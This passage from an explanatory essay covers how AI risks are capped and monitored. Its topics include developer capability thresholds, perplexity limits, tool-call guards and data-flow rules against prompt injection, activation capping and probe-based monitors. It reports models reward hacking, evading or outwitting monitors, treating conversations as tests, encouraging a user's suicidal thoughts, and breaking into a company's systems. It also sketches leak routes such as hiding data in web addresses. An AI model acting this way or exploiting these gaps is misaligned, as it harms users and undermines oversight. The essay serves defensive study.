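- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm".
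- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, its severe harms are "immediately felt", or they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Three capabilities qualified in the 2025 version: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

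The last criterion excludes most delayed harms. Doctors who lose skill over several months don't suffer an immediate catastrophe, and they can recover by practicing without the software. A delayed harm can still qualify if it is irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment would be. But it must also meet the second criterion, and no test of a single model closely tracks how much influence people will have over their governments in 20 years. Social harms also have trouble meeting the "net new" criterion, because propaganda and emotional manipulation are much older than chatbots. A developer would have to show that AI changes their scale or cost enough to count as a different outcome.

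AI rules have good reason to focus on sudden, irreversible harms. If the first case kills thousands of people, its lessons come too late for them, so safeguards have to be ready beforehand. If a harm develops slowly and can be repaired, a company can release a model, watch what happens and make corrections. This works only if somebody is watching and can identify the cause. The Polish colonoscopy study could detect a loss of skill only because the four centers still performed some procedures without AI.

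The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to the change log for the 2025 version, OpenAI will now handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't list the criteria they fail, though the same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that the capability was not yet well enough understood.

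OpenAI's argument about society is reasonable, since a model test can't show whether an election was fair. But in practice, the framework never requires OpenAI to hold back a model because of its measured persuasive ability.

### Levels described in words

OpenAI defines a High and a Critical threshold for each capability it tracks. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The definitions mostly use words rather than numbers. For biology, High means that a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

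Self-improvement is the only category defined using a physical quantity, which is time. A model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the first test a leading indicator and the second a lagging indicator. The second is easy to measure with a calendar, but it would be a poor interlock because a company that waited three months to confirm the trend would already have produced about three new generations at one every four weeks.

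OpenAI connects the verbal definitions to numbers through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. A group of OpenAI leaders examines the results, can ask for further studies such as laboratory trials, and makes a judgment based on all the evidence, not just the scores. The company's leadership can accept or reject that judgment. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

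The cybersecurity threshold was seriously tested in 2026. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The largest planned run remained on hold. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, the first to get that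 rating.

Acting as soon as a danger can't be ruled out works like a safety margin, and it gave OpenAI 25 days it would have lost by waiting for a firm finding. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But OpenAI's warning came later than one from a compute threshold would have, since Astra already existed and staff were using it. OpenAI was still defining some of the required security controls in the weeks that followed.

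Coverage failed in a way that resembles Loy-Lange. Before the August announcement, an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and no other OpenAI model had a Critical rating, so the intrusion came from a model that OpenAI placed below its highest level of danger. A correctly set capability threshold can still fail to prevent an accident that depends on what a model can access and how it behaves.

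OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment.

### Measurable tiers, except for manipulation

European rules also push companies to define risk levels for manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do.

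OpenAI wrote its governance framework, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), partly to meet this code. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document has three tiers each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

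Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines a level for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The definition sets no threshold for a substantial change, and Google DeepMind's experiments showed that counting a model's manipulative tactics would be little help in finding one.

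| Harm | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | 2 levels | 3 tiers | 2 levels |
| Cyberattacks | 2 levels | 3 tiers | 1 level |
| Loss of control, including self-improvement | 2 levels, for self-improvement only | 3 tiers, mostly exploratory | 3 levels |
| Manipulation | None | None | 1 exploratory level |
| Emotional dependence, loss of skill | None | None | None |

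One law does set a numerical threshold for something close to dependence. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, though the user can ignore the reminder and carry on.

Google's method for setting alert thresholds is closer to engineering practice than the definitions are. It sets each "alert threshold" far enough below the critical level that a model still under the alert at one full assessment should not reach the critical level before the next. This is the earlier inequality, (F − L) / r > d, with the interval between assessments as the delay. If scores on a test rise by 12 points a year and Google assesses its models every six months, the alert has to be at least 6 points below the critical level. If the rate of progress doubles, Google has to lower the alert by another 6 points or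 assess its models every three months, and the framework provides for both.

Google publishes no values for these thresholds, which may combine test scores with expert opinion. It also allows itself to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. This is sensible if the first estimate was too cautious, but it would also be the easiest way to keep a release on schedule. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies because they don't know the old value or the new one.

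In the second tier of OpenAI's governance framework, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and in the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control. This makes loss of control hard to measure, because a model that has reached either tier might produce the same test results as one that hasn't. Reactor designers faced a similar problem with ΔT, the temperature difference across the core, which becomes unreliable if the water leaving the core boils. They designed the reactor to shut down before that could happen. The AI equivalent is to act while the tests still work, at a lower and less dangerous level of skill at deception.

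### How many numbers describe a model's ability

Separate tests for biology, hacking and deception might be unnecessary if models' abilities in all three rose and fell together. Scores on standard benchmarks largely do. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single underlying factor accounted for roughly 80 percent of the variation in scores across about 100 language models, and that three factors accounted for about 97 percent.

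Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a single score that draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts that the model's share of correct answers will be

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 should get 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27 percent on one of difficulty 160. The model and benchmark estimates are those that best fit all the known scores at once. A second analysis from the organization, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found another, smaller factor that distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

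Alert thresholds need updating because the rate of progress on the index can change. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A buffer that would last a year at the slower rate lasts about five months at the faster one.

Capability does seem to have a small set of variables, since one or two numbers predict most of what a typical model can do. Under the state postulate, two properties describe the air in any tank, whoever filled it, but benchmark scores move together because developers have trained their models on similar data and for many skills at once. A developer with another aim can break the pattern. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would score zero on a general knowledge test because it can't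 read the questions. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train specifically for benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

The variation a general factor leaves out may also be the part that matters. Two models could both score 150 even if one developer had removed all dangerous virology from the training text and the other had added more.

A low capability score can still rule out some harms. A model that can't write a working program can't hack a bank, so a cap on general ability would prevent sophisticated cyberattacks by AI even if nobody understood exactly how they happen. The cap would be stricter than a limit on hacking ability alone, but any model that met it would also meet that limit. A cap doesn't work for harms that require little ability. Any capability threshold worth having would have allowed ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' sentences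 back into questions. Some people confided in it anyway, and the secretary of the scientist who wrote it reportedly asked him to leave the room while she used it.

### A limit on prediction error

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to build a limit on a simpler quantity than benchmark scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on, then for n tokens

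log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. At 0.69, the model is on average as uncertain about each token as someone guessing a coin toss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. In the proposal, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge between about 0.70 and 0.68, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The range is therefore a forecast of important changes, and neither end corresponds to a known failure.

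Davidmanheim objects that the figures aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is 980 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,750, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

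A harder problem is that models improve after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with its own curve and three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites one of Anthropic's comparisons, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports another, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

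Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. For 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in Epoch's index. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best downloadable reasoning models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold, especially if a limit leads companies to work harder on other ways to improve their models.

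Kaplan expects this. In his view, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions, so the limit could make the hazard worse. Companies could also easily raise their models' perplexity on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. They still consider a cap worthwhile, though less good than other ways to slow development. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

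### Proxies that call for a closer look

Many of these objections are weaker if crossing a threshold leads to an investigation instead of a shutdown. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of which could seriously help an attacker, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including nine of the ten. Regulators can then examine 30 models thoroughly instead of 200 superficially. This works even if nothing special happens at the threshold, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation. This is the best defense of compute thresholds, and it fits the EU's law, under which a model above the threshold has to undergo assessment but can still go on sale.

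A compute threshold can miss more dangerous models over time even if compute is still measured accurately. Suppose a threshold catches nine of ten dangerous models. If more efficient training then brings five of those nine below the threshold, regulators will find only four and may conclude that AI has become safer. California's law therefore requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. Adding a capability threshold would catch some of the models that the compute threshold misses, but someone would have to test models that nothing else had flagged.

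The closer evaluation that a threshold triggers must also be able to detect danger. For biological weapons, evaluators can give novices a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help and compare how far they get. For manipulation, Google's alert would bring in experts, but they have no agreed measure of when a change in beliefs is dangerous. OpenAI's alternative, monitoring after release, can uncover influence campaigns and supply better data, but only after people have been exposed.

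## Limits on an AI system's actions and internal activity

Developers test a model's abilities before release and look for influence campaigns afterward. While an AI system is running, a computer can also read quantities from moment to moment, such as the money the system has tried to spend or the numbers inside its neural network. These quantities are more like a pressure reading than a benchmark score is, because an automatic device can respond to them before the system takes its next step.

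### Money, files, messages and reach

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email program, a payment service or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names it and gives details, such as an email's recipient and text, and an ordinary program carries out the request. Engineers can add a check to that program to count the money spent, files changed and messages sent, and to compare every recipient or outside computer with a list.

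These limits meet three of the four conditions better than a pressure limit does. The readings are exact because a payment request contains the amount, such as $180. The owner can set the threshold by choosing how much money to risk, so it doesn't have to be found by experiment. The program can hold a request while checking it, so nothing exceeds the limit in the meantime, whereas pressure overshoots while a valve opens.

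The spending count also has to stay accurate when several copies of an agent run at once. Suppose the cap is $500 and the copies have spent $400 in total. If two of them each ask to pay $80 at the same moment, and the program checks both requests before it records either payment, it approves both and the total reaches $560. To prevent this, the program has to set the money aside as soon as it approves a request.

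Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI with simpler guards because nobody understands a neural network well enough to vouch for it directly. Testing can't provide enough assurance where the stakes are very high. Engineers would have to run a system for about 115,000 years to show by testing alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which is the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners. A spending check, by contrast, might be a few dozen lines of code that a person can read and prove correct. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guards for a driverless car often need AI themselves to perceive the road. A guard on payments doesn't need AI to find the amount and the account number, because both are already in the request.

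Progent, a system that Tianneng Shi and colleagues described in 2025, enforces limits of this kind. Someone writes rules for each tool, such as "allow transfers only to these accounts". When the agent requests an action, Progent checks the tool and the details of the request against these rules. If the request breaks them, Progent blocks it and notifies the agent, which can then try another way to do its job. Otherwise, Progent passes the request on. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and banking. In the benchmark's attacks, the messages and files the agent reads contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. Progent cut the attack success rate from 41 percent to about 2 percent.

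### A bakery's agent

Suppose a bakery that supplies cafés uses an AI agent to order ingredients and answer email. The agent may pay at most $200 at a time and $500 a day, and only to the bank accounts of 12 suppliers. It may email only 40 addresses, which belong to staff, suppliers and customers.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays $5,000 to an unknown account | Blocked |
| Emails the payroll file to an unknown address | Blocked |
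| Pays a supplier $180 for flour nobody needs | Allowed |
| Emails the payroll file to a café on the list | Allowed |
| Tells a café that a walnut cake contains no nuts | Allowed |
| Never pays the insurance bill | Nothing to block |

The caps limit the bakery's losses through payments to $500 a day, whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or a misunderstanding. But if nobody looks at the accounts for a month, the agent could waste $15,000 without breaking a rule, so the owner also needs to set a monthly cap or check the accounts regularly.

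The message about the walnut cake could kill someone, yet it costs nothing and goes to an approved recipient. No cap or recipient list could block it without also blocking the correct answer, because the harm depends on what the text means. The monitor can't prevent the unpaid insurance bill either, because it can only block requests, not make a payment the agent never requested.

The payroll file is an easier case. The agent is allowed to read the file and to send data to the café, so it satisfies each rule separately. The harm comes from combining the two actions, which a program can detect if it tracks where data came from and who may see it.

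### Rules about where data may flow

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One of its examples is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, where the meeting notes contain both his address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: fetch the notes, find the address and the document's name in them, fetch the document, and send it.
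2. Another language model, which has no access to any tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and the name.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every piece of data, recording its source and who may read it. Anything computed from that data inherits the label.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for instance that the recipient must already have permission to read the document. If not, it blocks the message or asks the user.

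An attacker who has altered the notes might cause the system to extract the wrong address, but can't add a new step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the notes. Even if the system extracts the wrong address, the policy keeps a confidential document from being sent there. CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks on AgentDojo with this protection, compared with 84 percent for an agent without it. It also needed nearly three times as much text from the models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

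With such a system, the bakery could label the payroll file as readable only by the owner and the bookkeeper, and the email to the café would fail. The message about the cake would still go out, because nothing in it is secret. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker's text can make the summary false without sending data anywhere it shouldn't go.

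The weak point of all these limits is that they may not cover every route an agent can use. A list of permitted email recipients doesn't stop an agent that can also open web pages from leaking a salary figure. The agent can put the figure in the address of a page it requests, and the site's owner can read it in the log. A command line offers hundreds of such routes. Owners can start with no tools and add only those the job requires, which keeps the list of routes short enough to examine. Limiting which computers an agent can reach is especially useful because it covers many routes at once, and it would have stopped the models that attacked real companies during Anthropic's security exercises.

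### Turning a model's activity into a number

The computation that produced a message might show whether it is harmful, even if the text doesn't. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which each of the model's layers changes in turn. In Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, each list contains 5,120 numbers.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find the direction for flattery, they might run the model on many flattering answers and many frank ones, average the activations of each set, and subtract the frank average from the flattering one. They then scale the difference to a length of 1, which gives a list of numbers v. To measure how far new activations h lie along that direction, they multiply the two lists entry by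 entry and add up the products. This sum is called the projection, written h · v.

In three dimensions, if h = (2, −1, 4) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection of h onto v is 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4. The calculation is the same in 5,120 dimensions and adds almost no computation to running the model.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, automated the search for such directions. Given a description of a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, their program writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. It then subtracts the model's average activations under the discouraging instructions from those under the encouraging ones. They tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When further training moved a model along one of these directions, the model usually showed more of the trait, with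 correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A developer could measure movement along these directions during training and notice a change in character before users did.

### A cap on leaving the assistant role

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that describes its whole character. They told three open models to play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost, and to answer 240 questions. They also recorded the models' answers in their usual role as a helpful assistant. The axis runs from the average role-playing activation to the average ordinary one, so a high projection onto it means that the model is behaving much as it usually does.

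Projections stayed high when simulated users asked for help with coding or writing, but fell in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one of these conversations, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its usual role as a distressed user became attached to it, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The projection was therefore a precursor variable there, but it may not always give much warning, because it depended far more on the user's latest message than on its own previous value.

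Lu and colleagues then used the projection as a limit, which they call activation capping. They chose a minimum value τ and had the computer apply this rule at several layers for every token:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

The rule changes the activations only if the projection is below τ, in which case it adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. In the three-dimensional example with τ = 5, the projection is 0.6 too low, so the rule adds 0.6 × v and changes h to (2.36, −1, 4.48), whose projection is exactly 5. The rest of the activations, which carry the subject of the conversation, do not change.

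The cap reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in tests on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which used 1,100 prompts designed to draw the models into harmful roles. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings raised them slightly. In replays of the troubling conversations, the capped models still offered sympathy but suggested that the user talk to other people. However, neither model was among the most capable, and neither used extended reasoning in these tests.

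### How the cap differs from an aircraft's limits

The cap resembles envelope protection in that it acts automatically and without delay, and works regardless of what the user types. Its measurement is also more reliable than an aircraft's, because a vane that measures angle of attack can freeze, while the computer calculates the projection directly from the numbers the model is using.

The limit itself has a much weaker basis. Engineers set an aircraft's maximum angle of attack after finding out where the wing stalls. Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 ordinary and role-playing responses and tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their projections. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, but no failure is known to begin at that value.

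The cap is also set at about the average projection of ordinary responses. If ordinary responses scatter evenly around that average, roughly half of them would fall below the cap, and the rule would adjust them even when nothing was wrong. This makes the cap closer to a constant, gentle correction than to a limit like stall protection, which an airline pilot can go a whole career without triggering.

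The projection is statistically related to harm. Lu and colleagues measured Qwen's projection as it played a role and then asked it a harmful question. The projection's correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Demon roles produced more harmful answers than angel roles, though both were about equally far from the assistant. Keeping a wing below its critical angle prevents a stall, but keeping the model above the cap still left about 40 percent as many harmful responses as before. At that rate, a set of prompts that had worked 70 percent of the time would still work 28 percent of the time.

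A limit taken from normal behavior also depends on whose behavior counts as normal. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate English runs scored 0.97 against each other. Spanish scored 0.91 against English, and Swahili scored 0.38. English was the only language in which the model's ordinary state was above the English cap. In the other 30, the cap would constantly change the model's default behavior, most of all in languages with little text on the web.

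This is the same kind of mistake as applying a limit from new fuel cladding to old cladding, and developers could fix it by calibrating each language separately. The English direction is still useful in other languages. Across nine languages, pushing the model toward the assistant end lowered the rate of harmful help from 51 percent to 23 percent, and when the push was strong, the English direction worked about as well as one from the language in use. But the problem was found only because someone thought to check languages. Users also differ in age, dialect and the subjects they ask about, and nobody has tested most of those differences.

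### Probes as alarms

Developers more often use activations to raise an alarm than to change the model. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and produces a score. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network contained and later used them as safety monitors.

One of the best recent results comes from the AI company Reflection AI, where Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe to detect when someone is using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe scores every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set its alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in the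 test, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text. The probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6 percent but needed an extra chip.

The 93.1 percent applies to fairly clear cases. Another AI model labeled the passages by answering a series of questions about policy, and it left a passage unlabeled when the answers were inconclusive. The probe also learned that model's judgment of harm, including any mistakes.

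Probes can detect some things that a reader of the text would miss. Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells such tools, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. It used simple code examples to find a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cheating that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed.

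No probe can detect a fact that never reached the model, such as a cold remedy the user doesn't mention. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model's activations are a fixed function of what it has read.

### When a good score makes a useless alarm

Researchers often rate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm.

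Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless sessions and 10 harmful ones. Eight harmless sessions get the highest scores, the 10 harmful ones come next, and the other 92 harmless ones come last. Each harmful session then scores higher than 92 percent of the harmless ones. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms in only 5 of the 100 harmless sessions, the alarm threshold has to be set within the top 8 scores, which all belong to harmless sessions, so the alarm misses all 10 harmful ones.

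Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, using a small Qwen model as the agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out an attacker's instructions. With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once. The test was small, and Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases. Other probes, set for 10 percent false alarms, gave them in 19 to 20 percent of cases because the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64 and 72 percent of cases when set for 5 percent false alarms.

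The more times a probe checks a task, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. If a probe has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step of a harmless task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, over ten steps and 64 percent over 20. Agents often take hundreds of steps, so an operator has to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate for a whole task.

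Setting such a threshold requires the same kind of sample as finding the weakest air tanks. An operator needs at least 29 independent harmless tasks to be 95 percent sure that no more than a tenth of harmless tasks will set off the alarm, and at least 59 to be equally sure that no more than a twentieth will. One of Gao's data sets had only 23, so no threshold qualified. Limiting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless conversations. A large developer could collect that many in an hour, but someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

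### A million conversations a day

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 involves a serious attempt at a cyberattack, which makes 100 a day. A probe that detects 93.1 percent of them catches 93. The number of false alarms depends on the other 999,900 conversations. If a person takes five minutes to review each alarm and works eight hours a day, the results are:

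| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 540 | 522 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 1 in 42 | 41 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 |

The top row uses the rate from the test on Beam, which is probably too high for ordinary traffic because the test's harmless sessions were chosen to be difficult. The middle row uses a figure from a different system, Anthropic's earlier safeguards against dangerous requests, which read text instead of activations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these safeguards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The bottom row shows the rate at which about half the alarms would be real. The table overstates how well the lower rates would work, because an operator who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms will catch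 fewer than 93 attacks.

A probe's alarms are much more reliable when the harm is common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of the attempts by three leading open models at common agent tasks. If half of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a probe with the same 93.1 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate raises about 490 alarms, of which 95 percent are real. The probe is therefore excellent for filtering cheating out of training, but nearly useless for deciding whose account to close, where the harm is rare.

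Developers therefore use probes, which take little compute, to select activity for more careful checks. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) passes suspicious exchanges from a simple probe to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, further automated investigation and then human reviewers. In the example above, suppose a second check dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the real ones. Reviewers would then receive about 500 false alarms and 88 real ones a day, which six or seven people could handle. However, 12 attacks a day would get through instead of 7. The calculation also assumes that whatever caused the probe to make a mistake doesn't cause the second check to make the same one.

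This arrangement is slower than an interlock. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam and found that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, but they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. To get that benefit, a service has to hold back the response or action until the probe has produced its score. It can do this for a tenth of a second without annoying users, but not for the five minutes a person needs.

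### Anthropic's judgment

Monitors that read activations may become more necessary as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

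Part of that work translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training favors informative descriptions, because leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, but it does not directly reward accuracy, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. Such a description can reveal problems that nobody had built a probe for, but it is text, so a person or another model still has to judge whether it indicates danger.

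The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for reading activations, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense, according to Lindsey's account of December 3, 2026.

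## The argument that a few conservative limits would be enough

Harm takes so many forms that no monitor is likely to recognize all of them. David Dalrymple, who led the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has argued that a monitor doesn't have to recognize them all to prevent the worst outcomes. Under his approach, people would choose a few limits strict enough to keep humanity alive and work out the rest later.

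Dalrymple's analogy is that people don't need to understand music deeply to protect their ears. They can be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report this analogy in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 guide that Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, proofread.

The analogy works because music damages hearing only through the pressure of sound on the ear. One limit can therefore cover every song, including songs nobody has written yet. The limit doesn't have to be exact either. A listener who sets it too low misses some harmless concerts, and even at 80 decibels NIOSH estimated an excess risk of only about 1 percent over a working life. But the limit protects only hearing, and a song played at 60 decibels can still incite a crowd to attack someone.

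Dalrymple wants a formal property, which he calls Q, that would do for human survival what the decibel limit does for hearing. Everything people would endorse after ideal reflection should imply Q, and Q should imply that nobody kills everyone. Because the gap between those two is enormous, many different properties might serve as Q, and a mistake in the details of one need not be fatal. Schneider's stricter rule takes the same approach, keeping a program from leaking secrets without needing to detect one. Dalrymple also points to the law, where he thinks increasingly formal definitions of forbidden acts have done a great deal to reduce harm, even though no legal code captures morality.

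Q is a safety limit, not a moral code, and D'Alessandro gives reasons to separate the two in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. A dishonest, abusive chatbot that only a few unbothered researchers can talk to is immoral but safe. An AI that faithfully maximized overall welfare could still be unsafe, since it might sacrifice human test subjects. He argues that even an AI that followed standard moral rules against doing harm would not necessarily be safe, so someone would still have to show that obeying a given set of rules keeps people alive. When the risk is catastrophic, he would put safety first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction.

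### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

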